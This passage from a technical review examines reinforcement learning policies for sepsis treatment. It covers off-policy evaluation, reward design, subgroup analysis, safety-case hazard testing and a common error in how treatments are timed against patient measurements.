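Zhang and colleagues reduced each patient's record to a series of visits to decision regions and left decisions in all other hours to the clinicians. With 19 regions and four treatments, there are at most 76 Q-values, so they could solve the Bellman equation directly, without a neural network. They did this for three rewards. The first depends only on whether the patient is alive after 30 days, and the second depends on the blood pressure in the next region. The third is the negative of the death rate among patients who received the same treatment in the same region.

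Each visit counts as a single decision, and its treatment is whatever the patient received at any time during it. This can make a useless drug look harmful. Suppose 100 patients enter a region. Forty recover and leave within an hour, before anyone treats them, and 5% of these die later. The other 60 stay longer, and half of them get a vasopressor that has no effect, so 20% die with or without it. Mortality is then 20% among treated patients and 11% among untreated ones.

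In off-policy evaluation, the learned policies scored between −0.48 and −0.30, compared with −0.67 for clinicians, on a scale where higher is better. Their effective sample sizes were 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for clinicians' own behavior, so the estimates used most of the sample. Some sepsis estimates rest on only a few dozen patients. The effective sample sizes are larger here partly because the policies include few decisions and offer only common treatments, and partly because the largest weights were capped. A patient who never enters a decision region would also keep her full weight under any policy, so the effective sample size may include patients for whom the policy has no advice. It also does not show how many patients support the advice in any one region.

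### Sensible and doubtful recommendations

A vasopressor, with or without fluids, was clinicians' most common choice in 10 of the 19 regions. The learned policies preferred it in only 7 or 8. Zhang and colleagues call this plausible because recent studies suggest that ICU patients get too much fluid. But that evidence is about fluids, and the difference they report is in vasopressor use.

The individual regions are more informative:

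| Region | Patients | Clinicians | Learned policies | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Slightly low pressure, other measurements not worrying | Usually a vasopressor, with or without fluids | No treatment (two of three) | Reasonable |
| 6 | High recent doses of both treatments, high oxygen needs | Vasopressor, with or without fluids | Both | Doubtful, because fluid may enter the lungs |
| 7 | High recent vasopressor doses | More often a vasopressor alone | Both | Doubtful, because doses are already high |
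| 17 and 18 | Lowest pressure, high lactate | Divided | No treatment (two of three) | Needs investigation |

In region 2, clinicians may have been treating a low blood pressure reading in patients who were otherwise well. The policy designed to raise blood pressure matched their decisions, as expected from its reward. In regions 6 and 7, the policies put less weight on earlier doses than clinicians did.

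In regions 17 and 18, the algorithm recommended less treatment for the sickest patients, as the 2017 and 2018 sepsis models did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients were likely to do badly whatever treatment they received, so the algorithm found little benefit in treating them. If so, its recommendation is nearly arbitrary and gives no reason to withhold treatment.

Another possible explanation, which Zhang and colleagues do not discuss, is the design of the rewards. The policies that recommended no treatment here were those aimed at raising blood pressure and at reducing mortality, which apparently received a reward at every visit. Under the blood pressure reward, a patient who dies at once scores −1, while one who passes through three more regions at −0.7 each and then survives scores about −2.1. The reward based on death rates also adds a penalty at every visit, so it too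 can score a quick death higher than a long recovery. The reward based only on survival avoids this problem because it has no penalty at each visit.

The main advantage of having only 19 regions is that clinicians can find such problems. Nobody could have examined thousands of recommendations from a deep network this way.

### A procedure for reading a disagreement

When a policy and clinicians disagree, the policy's treatment may be better. But the policy may also be extrapolating beyond its data, lack information the clinicians had, or reflect chance patterns in the records. The four checks below, done in order, can narrow down the explanation.

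Clinicians reviewing a recommendation should count how many similar patients received the recommended treatment, counting people rather than hours. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) reproduced the AI Clinician's method and looked for aggressive recommendations that clinicians had rarely followed. In one patient state, the policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a moderate dose of vasopressor. Clinicians had made that choice in 6 of 632 cases, and their most common choice was 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor.

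If the records contain enough similar patients who received the policy's recommended treatment, extrapolation is not the main reason it disagrees with clinicians. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) use this count as a rule in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*. Their policy departs from clinicians' choices only if similar patients received the treatment at least a set number of times and the treatment's estimated value is no lower than that of usual care. The rule uses a number rather than a share, so it avoids the weakness of conservative Q-learning in rare conditions. Even a large count does not remove confounding by indication.

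**Reviewers can check how much clinicians' choices varied.** If nearly all clinicians chose one treatment and the policy recommends another, they may have avoided the policy's choice because of a known danger. If clinicians were divided, as in region 17, the policy is not recommending something they all avoid. Variation that comes from doctors' habits is more useful for this check than variation that reflects how ill the patients were.

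Variation in treatment may still have little visible effect on patients. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained 81 models on records of 33,779 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV and a second database. The models predicted how three measures of severity, including the SOFA score, would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Adding the doses of fluid and vasopressor that clinicians gave in those hours hardly improved the predictions. Replacing the true doses with zeros, or shuffling them between patients, changed the error by at most 0.1 standard deviations.

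Clinicians gave similar patients different doses. Park and colleagues could not predict the doses well from the patient's condition, especially for fluids. Yet this variation had little measurable effect on severity, perhaps because a range of doses works about equally well. If so, a policy that chooses among them can offer little benefit, and a large estimated benefit deserves suspicion.

The result is weaker evidence that treatment does not matter. Park and colleagues acknowledge that better models might make more use of the doses, and that filling in missing measurements may have made patients look more alike than they were. Confounding by indication could also hide a benefit of treatment. An average over two million hours can obscure a few decisions that matter a great deal, and Park and colleagues suggest limiting the data to the most important decision points.

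Clinicians can check a patient's notes for information missing from the model's data. Ji and colleagues read the notes of a patient for whom the policy recommended 848 mL of fluid. She was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, but her scans had shown signs of fluid in the lungs, and her doctors were giving her drugs to remove it. In another case, the model predicted survival in every simulation for a patient who died. That patient's notes showed advanced lung cancer.

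Such a discovery can settle a case because it shows what information the policy lacked. Finding nothing does not rule out confounding, because the notes may omit the reasons for a treatment. Zhang and colleagues read the notes of 50 patients whose clinicians had departed from the policy and found general plans, such as reducing the vasopressor as tolerated, but no reasons for specific treatments. In some of their example cases, the reviewers had to infer that the low pressure probably came from sedation for a breathing tube. For patients like those in region 17, the most important thing to look for is a decision to stop life-prolonging treatment.

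Specialists reviewing a disagreement should see the patient's condition at the time and the two treatments, without knowing the outcome or which treatment the model chose. Otherwise, they might prefer a choice because a colleague or a computer made it. Zhang and colleagues describe no such blinded comparison, and clinicians' feedback had already shaped the model they were inspecting.

Several specialists should judge many cases, because three specialists choosing at random between two treatments would all side with the policy one time in eight. Specialists can also agree because they share a mistaken habit. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* raises the objection that sepsis resuscitation has no ground truth, although the study used an independent panel of intensivists to confirm which recommendations were unsafe. Blinded review can show that a recommendation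 is medically acceptable, but a trial is needed to show whether it saves more lives than usual care.

### Searching for groups that a policy may harm

These checks apply to disagreements someone has already noticed. The SOFA bands of 2017 were one way to look for more, but a policy may fail in a group that no SOFA cut-off separates. Keramati, Gottesman and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, let the data suggest the groups. For any group of *N* patients, they estimate the policy's benefit over usual care as

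$$\hat T=\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)\,G_i$$

Here *w* is a patient's importance weight and *G* is her outcome, so the formula subtracts the outcomes patients had from those expected under the policy. The algorithm splits patients into two groups by a measurement such as age or heart rate, then splits each group again. It searches for groups with large benefits or harms and stops when further splits no longer improve its score.

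Small groups produce extreme estimates by chance, so the score includes a penalty for uncertainty. It uses an upper limit on the variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat T)\le G_{\max}^2\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{ESS}}-\frac1N\right)$$

If survival is scored 0 or 1, the estimated benefit for a group of 1,000 patients could have a standard error of up to 18 percentage points when the effective sample size is 30, and up to 2.6 points when it is 600. Clinicians can set the smallest benefit or harm they would care about, such as a 10-point change in survival. The researchers use one set of patients to find the groups and another to estimate the benefit, because a group chosen for its extreme result will look less extreme in new patients.

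In a sepsis simulator, Keramati and colleagues compared a policy that used fewer vasopressors with one that used less mechanical ventilation. The first was better on average but worse for patients with diabetes, and their search identified this group. In the longest simulations, the search produced an average of 4 groups with its safeguards against small samples and 26 without them.

The MIMIC-III results are less certain. Keramati and colleagues tested a policy estimated to help patients on average, with an effective sample size of 146.8. Their algorithm found five groups of patients, and the policy seemed likely to harm two of them. They warn that noise affects both how the algorithm forms the groups and how it estimates the policy's benefit for each one. The result is a reason to examine those two groups, but it does not show that the policy would harm them.

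They also tested a policy that used vasopressors more often, and found apparent harm in three groups with higher SOFA scores. An intensivist agreed that sicker patients might be at greater risk. But confounding by indication would produce the same pattern, and we can't tell from the intensivist's agreement which explanation is right.

Keramati and colleagues note in an earlier version of the article that the method groups patients by their condition at the start. A patient who arrives moderately ill and becomes severely ill on the second day stays in her original group. The search can therefore miss harm that occurs only once patients are severely ill.

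### Finding the records that drive an estimate

Another approach looks for individual records with too much influence. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, remove one recorded step at a time and calculate how much the policy's estimated value changes:

$$\tilde I_j=\frac{|\hat v_{-j}-\hat v|}{|\hat v|}$$

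The estimate is *v̂* with all records and *v̂*₋ⱼ without record *j*. Clinicians then look at every record whose removal changes the estimate by more than 5%.

The researchers applied this method to 346 ICU patients with low blood pressure, covering 6,863 steps. Six steps changed the estimate by more than the limit, one of them by 29%. At that step, the record showed a sharp, untreated fall in blood pressure, but the patient was alert and had normal urine output. An intensivist concluded that the reading was wrong or the fall unimportant. At another step, a treatment appeared to come an hour too late, probably because its time was recorded incorrectly. After the researchers corrected each record, the step no longer had a large influence on the estimate.

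Some influential records do not need expert review. If a record leads to a condition in which no similar patient received the treatment the policy would give next, the estimate depends on a course of treatment that the data do not cover. Gottesman and colleagues then declare that the policy cannot be evaluated.

Records with few neighbors tend to have more influence, which should help expose weak evidence about unusual patients. But an average over all patients can hide weak evidence about the very sickest. If one record changes the estimated survival of severe patients by 50 percentage points, but they make up only 1% of the cohort, the overall estimate changes by half a point and the record is not flagged for review. Researchers should therefore repeat the calculation within each severity group.

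### Chance findings and different illnesses with one score

Searching many groups makes false discoveries likely. If a policy has no effect in any of 19 independent regions and researchers test each at the usual 5% level, there is a 62% chance that at least one will show a significant effect. Dividing the 5% by 19 keeps the overall risk below 5%, but researchers then need about 2.4 times as many patients to get equally narrow intervals. Trying several rewards or ways of forming the groups further raises the chance of a false result.

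Estimates for small groups are imprecise. With 10 patients on each of two treatments and mortality near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference in mortality extends 44 percentage points in either direction. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that where overlap is limited, a favorable value for a subgroup may be weakly identified, meaning that the data fit very different true values almost equally well. Ranking groups by estimated benefit makes this worse and, as *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) points out, can lead to unstable decisions. For example, a group with an estimated benefit of 15 points, give or take 20, would rank above one with a benefit of 5 points, give or take 2, though only the second benefit is reasonably certain.

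Fixed SOFA bands limit the number of tests but can combine very different patients. One man scores 16 because his lungs, circulation, brain and kidneys are failing. Another scores 16 because his liver, clotting, brain and kidneys are failing, but he needs no vasopressor. If a policy lowers mortality from 60% to 50% in patients like the first and raises it from 60% to 70% in an equal number like the second, mortality in the band stays at 60% and the analysis would find no effect.

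Researchers should therefore choose a few groups for medical reasons and define them before seeing any outcomes. They must measure severity before the treatment decision, because vasopressors raise the SOFA score. They should also specify in advance the policy, the outcome, the evaluation method, the smallest difference that would matter to patients, and the correction for multiple tests. Finally, they should set a minimum effective sample size for each group and report no estimate for any group that falls below it.

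A search like the one by Keramati and colleagues can still suggest patient groups that nobody had thought of. Researchers then need to test those groups in patients whose data were not used in the search, preferably from another hospital, with the same rules fixed beforehand.

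## Testing a sepsis policy against known hazards

When a group of patients is too small for an estimate of survival, researchers can still examine what a policy recommends for them. Some recommendations are dangerous whatever the records seem to show, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated. Researchers can define these recommendations beforehand and count how often a policy makes them, without knowing which patients survived.

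### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (ICHI 2020), Jia, Burden and colleagues counted abrupt changes in vasopressor dose. The vasopressor norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so dose changes act quickly, and clinicians normally make them gradually. A sudden drop can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

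The researchers trained a policy much as Raghu and colleagues had done in 2017 and tested it on 2,160 patients from MIMIC-III. The median doses of its five vasopressor levels were 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. They defined a dangerous shift as a change of 0.786 between consecutive time steps, which is a move from no vasopressor to the highest level or back.

Clinicians made such a change in 57 patients (2.6%), while the policy recommended it for 756 (35%). The usual evaluations had not revealed this difference. The policy's estimated value was 10.9, compared with 7.16 for clinicians, and mortality in its dose-gap plot was lowest at a gap of zero.

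The 35% comes from applying the policy to recorded stays, in which each patient's condition reflects the doses clinicians gave. If clinicians had followed the policy instead, the patient's condition after the first jump would have been different, so the figure doesn't predict how many patients would experience a jump. But whatever the exact rate, a system that recommends no vasopressor at noon and the maximum dose at four o'clock is hard to use safely.

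To reduce the jumps, Jia and colleagues added the change from the previous vasopressor dose to the patient's state. They also added a penalty to the error that the network minimizes in training:

$$\lambda_2\,\max\big(|V_{\text{change}}|-0.75,\;0\big)$$

*V*_change is the recommended dose minus the dose in the previous step, and λ₂ sets the strength of the penalty. The retrained policy recommended a dangerous change in 170 patients (7.9%), 78% fewer than before but still three times the number for clinicians. Its estimated value fell to 8.07, which removed about three quarters of its apparent advantage over clinicians. Either smoother dosing leads to more deaths, or much of the advantage was never real. The second explanation seems more likely, given how unreliable such estimates have been.

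The penalty and the count both miss jumps from level 1 to level 4. Such a jump is 0.746, just under the limit of 0.75, but it is only 5% smaller than the jump the researchers call dangerous. A policy could replace many of its counted jumps with these and look much safer.

Taken literally, the formula would also have little influence on training. A network learns through small adjustments to its parameters, and these almost never change which treatment has the highest Q-value. The penalty therefore usually stays the same and can't guide the adjustments. Unless the software calculates the penalty differently, the improvement may come from the added information about dose changes or from chance. Jia and colleagues report only one retrained policy, and in Lu and colleagues' experiments, changing only the random seed shifted the recommendations considerably.

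### From a single hazard to a safety case

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) explain how they identified this hazard. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers went through the steps of sepsis treatment with a list of guidewords, a technique from the chemical industry. They listed giving no vasopressor under "omission", giving an unnecessary one under "commission", and delay under "late". Under "incorrect" they listed the wrong drug, a wrong dose and a sudden change of dose. They left out "early" because researchers still disagree about whether starting vasopressors earlier helps.

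They found 19 possible causes for the sudden change alone. Some have nothing to do with the policy, such as a kinked line or a nurse's calculation error. Five concern how the policy was built, including its reward and its training data. Another is a doctor who trusts the computer too much and accepts a bad recommendation.

The team then wrote a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators require safety cases in the nuclear and rail industries, and NHS standards require them for health software. The team's argument is a tree whose top claim is that the risks of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis are under control. This claim divides into one for each drug, and the vasopressor claim divides into one for each hazard. Under each hazard, the tree lists the barriers against it, such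 as pump alarms, staff training and the design of the policy, and under each barrier, the evidence that it works.

Only the safety case's branch on sudden dose changes is complete. It mainly requires that such changes in the policy's recommendations be "close to clinician practice". Jia and colleagues read "close" generously when they judged that the retrained policy met this requirement, since 8% of patients had sudden changes under the policy and 3% did under clinicians. A numerical limit chosen before the test would have prevented dispute over what counts as close. Still, a safety case makes such a judgment easy to find and dispute, which a single figure for estimated survival does not.

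### Four dangerous scenarios for the AI Clinician

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested the AI Clinician in four scenarios. Komorowski and colleagues had learned this policy from MIMIC-III. Clinical experts chose the scenarios to represent too little or too much of each drug. Pressures in the table are in mm Hg. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

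| Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | Data points with this condition | Clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: mean arterial pressure under 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| B: mean arterial pressure over 95 | Highest vasopressor level | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C: mean arterial pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
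| D: mean arterial pressure 75 or more, over 10 L of accumulated fluid, central venous pressure 15 or more | Highest fluid level | 9,409 | 37% |

Clinicians made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 data points, or 2.2%. The AI Clinician did so at 20,079, about 7% fewer. It did better than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in C was not statistically significant.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision. They had found by trial and error that this was enough to change its behavior. Dangerous recommendations fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' figure. The new policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably because the penalty discouraged it from leaving low blood pressure untreated.

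The 18,929 dangerous recommendations that remain matter more than the 12% reduction, because a policy should hardly ever recommend something dangerous enough to be defined as a hazard in advance. One likely reason for the modest improvement is that the AI Clinician gives the same advice to every patient it groups into the same state. Suppose 5% of the patients in one state have a blood pressure under 55. Recommending no treatment in that state loses an average of only 1.5 points, so the policy will still recommend it if it seems 5 points better for the other 95%.

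A fixed rule that checks the patient's own blood pressure would block the advice every time. In the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Festor and Komorowski recall that Jia identified the AI Clinician's lack of such rules as a potential hazard during the safety review. A penalty is also weaker than a rule where data are sparse. The researchers penalized dangerous decisions that clinicians had made in the training records, so if no patient in a given condition had received the dangerous treatment, there was nothing to penalize.

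The figures are poor evidence that the policy is safer than clinicians, because the clinicians' rates are not error rates. Patients whose low blood pressure went untreated tended to have lower SOFA scores and lactate, so their clinicians may have reasonably decided to wait. Some patients were probably dying and no longer receiving full treatment, although Festor and colleagues tried to exclude them. Others may have needed an unusually high pressure, for example after some brain hemorrhages. *Artificial intelligence in health care* also notes that no single blood pressure target suits every patient with sepsis.

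Festor and colleagues also conclude that the safety penalties did not substantially reduce performance. On a scale that originally ran from −100 to +100, they estimated the value of the original policy at 99.5, the retrained policy at 90 and the clinicians at 0. These values would mean that almost nobody died under the original policy and that about half of the clinicians' patients died. But 90-day mortality in the original study was 22.5%, so these estimates can't show how much the penalties reduced performance.

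Festor and colleagues followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method developed at the University of York for building safety cases. Researchers using it start from harm to patients and turn each hazard into a requirement for the model. They then test the model, change it and test it again, recording which hazard each test result addresses. Festor and colleagues covered the requirements, the training and part of the testing. They left out AMLAS's checks of the data and its tests in actual use, so their work supports only part of a safety case.

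### Learning which treatments to avoid

Experts can write rules only for dangers they know. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) tried to find dangers in the records themselves. They define a dead end as a condition in which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Their method flags treatments to avoid because they are likely to lead to a dead end, rather than recommending the best treatment.

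The central requirement, which they call the security condition, is

$$P_D(s,a)+F_D(s,a)\ge\lambda\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\pi(s,a)\le 1-\lambda$$

*P_D* is the probability that treatment *a* takes a patient in state *s* into a dead end, and *F_D* is the probability that she dies immediately. If these total 80%, a policy may choose the treatment at most 20% of the time.

Nobody can observe *P_D* directly, so Fatemi and colleagues use a Q-value with an unusual reward: −1 for death, 0 for everything else, and no discounting. With the sign reversed, this value, *Q_D*, is the lowest possible probability of death after the treatment, assuming the best care from then on. That probability includes both *P_D* and *F_D*, so any policy that obeys

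$$\pi(s,a)\le 1+Q_D(s,a)$$

also meets the security condition. A separate network estimates the highest possible probability of recovery, *Q_R*, as a check.

The condition is useful only while a dead end can still be avoided. In a dead end, *Q_D* is −1 for every treatment, so the policy would have to choose each one with a probability of zero, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to one.

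Fatemi and colleagues trained the networks on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and tested them on 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died. They gave a treatment a red flag if *Q_D* was below −0.25 and *Q_R* was below 0.75. A red flag means the estimated risk of death was at least 25% even with the best later care. Twenty-four hours before the end of the record, 12.2% of the treatments given to patients who died had a red flag, compared with 0.6% of those given to survivors. Four hours before the end, the figures were 20.1% and 0.5%.

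In the whole cohort, 9.6% of patients died. Among 1,000 patients with that death rate, the 24-hour figures correspond to red flags for about 12 of the 96 who die and 5 of the 904 who survive. Most flagged patients would later die, but about 84 of the 96 who die would have no red flag a day before death.

It is much less clear whether the flagged treatments did any harm. Doses of both drugs rose sharply around the time the estimated values began to fall, 4 to 8 hours before a patient's first flag. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have contributed to the decline, and that better treatments were available. But clinicians raise doses because a patient is getting worse, so confounding by indication would produce the same pattern. The researchers note that survivors and non-survivors had similar SOFA scores before the flag. This makes a large recorded difference between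 the groups less likely, but they could still have differed in ways the database doesn't capture.

Decisions to stop treatment can also produce false dead ends. The record of a patient who dies can end when staff disconnect life support, and clinical notes for the example patients mention families choosing comfort care. If doctors stopped treating everyone in a certain condition, all of those patients would die, and the method would flag the condition as a dead end even if treatment could have saved some of them. Using that flag to justify stopping treatment would repeat the original decision without new evidence. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags in isolation to exclude patients from treatment.

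### Does avoiding harm need less data?

Fatemi and colleagues describe finding treatments to avoid as "an exponentially smaller problem" than finding the best policy. With 25 treatments and 18 decisions, there are about 10²⁵ possible courses of treatment, and the best choice now depends on the choices that follow. In a dead end, the later choices don't matter, because the patient dies whatever is chosen. The proof therefore requires accurate values only for dead ends, provided the other values are not too optimistic.

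The proof reduces the number of values the computer must get right, but not necessarily the number of patients it needs data from. Its conditions are also hard to meet. In a simple table of Q-values, researchers can start every value at −1, so that each treatment counts as fatal until the records show otherwise, but untried treatments then stay marked as fatal. A neural network avoids this by extrapolating, but it may overestimate the value of a treatment absent from the records, which would break the guarantee. The sepsis networks used ordinary double Q-learning without correction for offline data, and Fatemi and colleagues expect some extrapolation error remained.

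It takes fewer patients to detect a large harm than a small benefit. If ten patients receive a treatment and all ten die, the 95% confidence interval for its mortality runs from 69% to 100%. In a condition that most patients survive, that is good reason to avoid the treatment, provided the ten were not sicker to begin with. Even a randomized trial would need roughly 1,560 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 50% mortality.

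This advantage shrinks for the sickest patients. If 80% of patients with some condition die under any treatment, all of a group of ten will die about 11% of the time, so ten deaths are weak evidence about the treatment they received. Clinicians also avoid treatments they know to be dangerous, so the records may contain no deaths from them at all. A written rule can supply this knowledge, which a policy could not learn from those records.

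### A policy can pass these tests and still be useless

A policy that gave every patient the same moderate dose of fluid and vasopressor at every step would always pass the ICHI test and all four of Festor and colleagues' scenarios. It would never change the dose suddenly, leave low blood pressure untreated or give the maximum of either drug. But it would also give vasopressors to thousands of people who don't need them. A policy that passes these tests avoids certain mistakes but may still not help patients.

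The list of mistakes is also incomplete. Festor and colleagues say they did not cover the hazards of giving fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. Some hazards can't be checked from the data. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid loss that the electronic record misses, which may lead a system to recommend more fluid when the clinician can see that the patient already has too much. A rule can also be wrong for an exceptional patient. Someone whose circulation suddenly collapses may need a high dose of vasopressor at once, so a strict limit on dose changes could delay the right treatment.

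These are good reasons not to take a passed test as evidence of benefit, but a failed test is still informative, even in a very small group. Gottesman and colleagues' policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients, and the records contained almost no untreated patients to judge that advice by. Scenario A can reveal a fault without such patients. Recommending no vasopressor and no fluid for a single patient with a SOFA score of 17 and a mean arterial pressure of 45 is enough to show that a policy has a serious fault.

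A small group provides limited evidence that a policy is safe. If a policy gives no dangerous advice to 20 severely ill patients, its true rate of dangerous advice could still be as high as 14%. Researchers can also test the policy on thousands of invented but medically plausible patients or, for a policy like the AI Clinician, read the recommendation for each of its 750 states. Scenario C, with only 661 data points, was too rare for a clear comparison with clinicians, but researchers can still look at every recommendation the policy made there.

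The published totals combine patients of all severities, and clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more often in less ill patients. A policy could therefore improve the total while still undertreating patients with SOFA scores over 15. Researchers should report that group's size and hazard counts separately, and set the acceptable limit before seeing the results.

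## The timing error that retrospective checks did not show

A hazard count, like an estimate of survival, makes sense only if the data pair each treatment with the condition that clinicians were responding to. Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo describe a common error in this pairing in *Off by a beat* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). Many researchers had paired each treatment with a summary of the time window in which it was given. The summary covers the whole window, so it includes measurements from after the treatment began, which clinicians did not have when choosing it. According to Emory University, where Tang works, 80% of the sepsis papers the group examined had this error, and Tang says that the group's own earlier work had it too.

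### One patient, hour by hour

Suppose the blood pressure of the woman with pneumonia falls all morning and her clinicians start norepinephrine at 1 p.m.

| Time | Mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) | Norepinephrine (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 a.m. | 68 | none |
| 9–10 a.m. | 64 | none |
| 10–11 a.m. | 58 | none |
| 11 a.m.–noon | 54 | none |
| Noon–1 p.m. | 52 | none |
| 1–2 p.m. | 66 | 0.15 |
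| 2–3 p.m. | 76 | 0.15 |
| 3–4 p.m. | 78 | 0.15 |

With the usual four-hour windows, her average pressure is 61 in the morning and 68 in the afternoon. The afternoon average looks nearly normal, although her pressure was 52 for an hour. From 4 to 8 p.m. her pressure averages 75, and her clinicians reduce the dose to 0.05. Using the dose levels given earlier, her doses are level 0 in the morning, level 2 in the afternoon and level 1 in the evening.

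The two ways of pairing these numbers tell the computer different things:

| Average pressure | Same-window pairing | Corrected pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | No vasopressor, then a rise to 68 | Level 2, then a rise to 68 |
| 68 | Level 2, then a rise to 75 | Level 1, then a rise to 75 |

In the same-window data, her pressure rises from 61 to 68 after "no vasopressor", so the recovery appears to result from withholding the drug, when norepinephrine caused it. Clinicians also appear to have chosen level 2 for a patient with a pressure of 68, when the pressure was actually 52.

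A policy trained on many records like hers could make opposite mistakes at the bedside. At noon, the latest complete summary is the morning's average pressure of 61, so the policy recommends no vasopressor even though her pressure is 54 and falling. At four o'clock, it has the afternoon average of 68 and recommends level 2, although her pressure is already 78.

To write the correction down, let *o* be the summary of a window, *u* the treatment given during it, and *k* the window's number. Each recorded step then consists of

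$$\text{same-window: }(o_k,\;u_k,\;o_{k+1})\qquad\qquad \text{corrected: }(o_k,\;u_{k+1},\;o_{k+1})$$

The correction moves the index of every treatment back by one step, so that the morning's summary is paired with the afternoon's treatment. Sun and Tang set up their sepsis data this way. Eighteen windows then give 17 pairs, because no summary precedes the treatment in the first window.

The state can still include *u*ₖ, because clinicians know at the end of a window what they gave during it. It should include this treatment because a pressure of 68 on norepinephrine is a worse sign than the same pressure without the drug. Sun and Tang's network uses past measurements and treatments.

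### What the simulations found

Tang, Yao and colleagues measured the effect of the error in simulations based on real clinical data. Policies trained with the error recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and did not change mortality. When the researchers removed the error, mortality fell by 8 to 10%.

Emory University does not say whether the 8 to 10% reduction is relative or in percentage points. If 130 of 1,000 patients die, as in the 2017 sepsis cohort, a relative reduction would save 10 to 13 of them, while a reduction in percentage points would save 80 to 100. A relative reduction is more plausible unless mortality in the simulator was much higher, because better doses of two drugs are unlikely to prevent most deaths from sepsis.

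The university's account also leaves out the simulator's assumptions, which affect how far the result can be trusted. Besides guesses about the effects of rare treatments, a simulator built from records needs a rule for which treatment acts on which condition. If that rule is the corrected pairing, a policy trained on corrected pairs has an advantage by design. The comparison would still show how much harm the timing error can do on its own, but not how many real patients a corrected policy would save.

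Some patient states are much more common than others, so "nearly half of patient states" does not mean nearly half of patients. The account also includes no results by severity, so any claim that the error harms the sickest patients most is an inference.

There is some reason to expect the timing error to be larger in sicker patients. The pairing matters only when something changes between windows, so the error should be largest in patients who are going into shock or coming out of it, and many of them will have high SOFA scores. A stable patient who needs no vasopressor for two days produces the same pairs either way. But a patient who stays on the highest dose for two days also produces nearly the same pairs, and he may be the sickest of all. The error therefore need not rise steadily with severity.

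### Why test data hide the error

Researchers normally test a policy on patients they kept out of training, but the same program prepares both sets of records, so both contain the same timing error. In the example, the test data would show the woman receiving level 2 at a pressure of 68. A policy trained with this error recommends level 2 at 68, so off-policy evaluation counts her treatment as matching the policy, and her survival raises the policy's estimated value. But the policy would have advised against the drug at noon, when she needed it.

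Records from another hospital would not reveal the problem if researchers cut them into windows and paired them in the same way. A larger test set would not reveal it either, because the error is the same in every record. A fair test gives the policy only the measurements available when a treatment decision was due, and compares its recommendation with what clinicians did next.

Analysis by severity has the same error, with the added complication that vasopressor treatment itself raises the SOFA score. Suppose the woman's score in the morning is 13, including 1 point for low blood pressure. Norepinephrine at 0.15 counts for 4 points instead, so her afternoon score is 16 even if nothing else changes. Same-window analysis therefore counts her as a patient with a score over 15 who received a vasopressor. If her clinicians had withheld the drug and her other organs had stayed the same, her score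 would have been 13, and she would have counted as a moderately ill patient who did not receive one.

Treated patients move into the highest severity regime while untreated ones stay below it, so the sickest patients appear to be treated more uniformly than they are. The corrected pairing groups the afternoon decision by the morning score of 13. This doesn't help with later decisions, because the evening dose is paired with an afternoon score that already counts the drug.

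### A one-step shift can reverse cause and effect

The correction can introduce its own error by making treatment look harmful, as confounding by indication does. Suppose the woman's pressure had held steady at 75 all morning and collapsed just after noon. The corrected data would show clinicians giving norepinephrine to a patient with a pressure of 75, whose average then fell to 68. The drug would appear to have lowered her blood pressure, even though clinicians gave it because her pressure had fallen.

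Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this happens with insulin. In the records of 12,238 ICU patients from MIMIC-IV, they found 39,342 cases in which clinicians raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading, typically 14 minutes later, and 2,049 in which clinicians lowered or stopped the insulin after a low reading. They divided the records into windows and paired each treatment with the summary of the window before it. In more than 70% of cases, the reading and the response fell into the same window, so the reading appeared to result from the insulin change it had prompted.

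A simple calculation explains why the share is so high. If the window boundaries fall at random, two events *d* minutes apart share a window of *W* minutes with probability

$$1-\frac{d}{W}\qquad (d\le W)$$

Two events 14 minutes apart have a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour window and a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour window. Frost and colleagues studied only insulin, but the figures for vasopressors may be similar because clinicians can also respond to a collapse in blood pressure within minutes.

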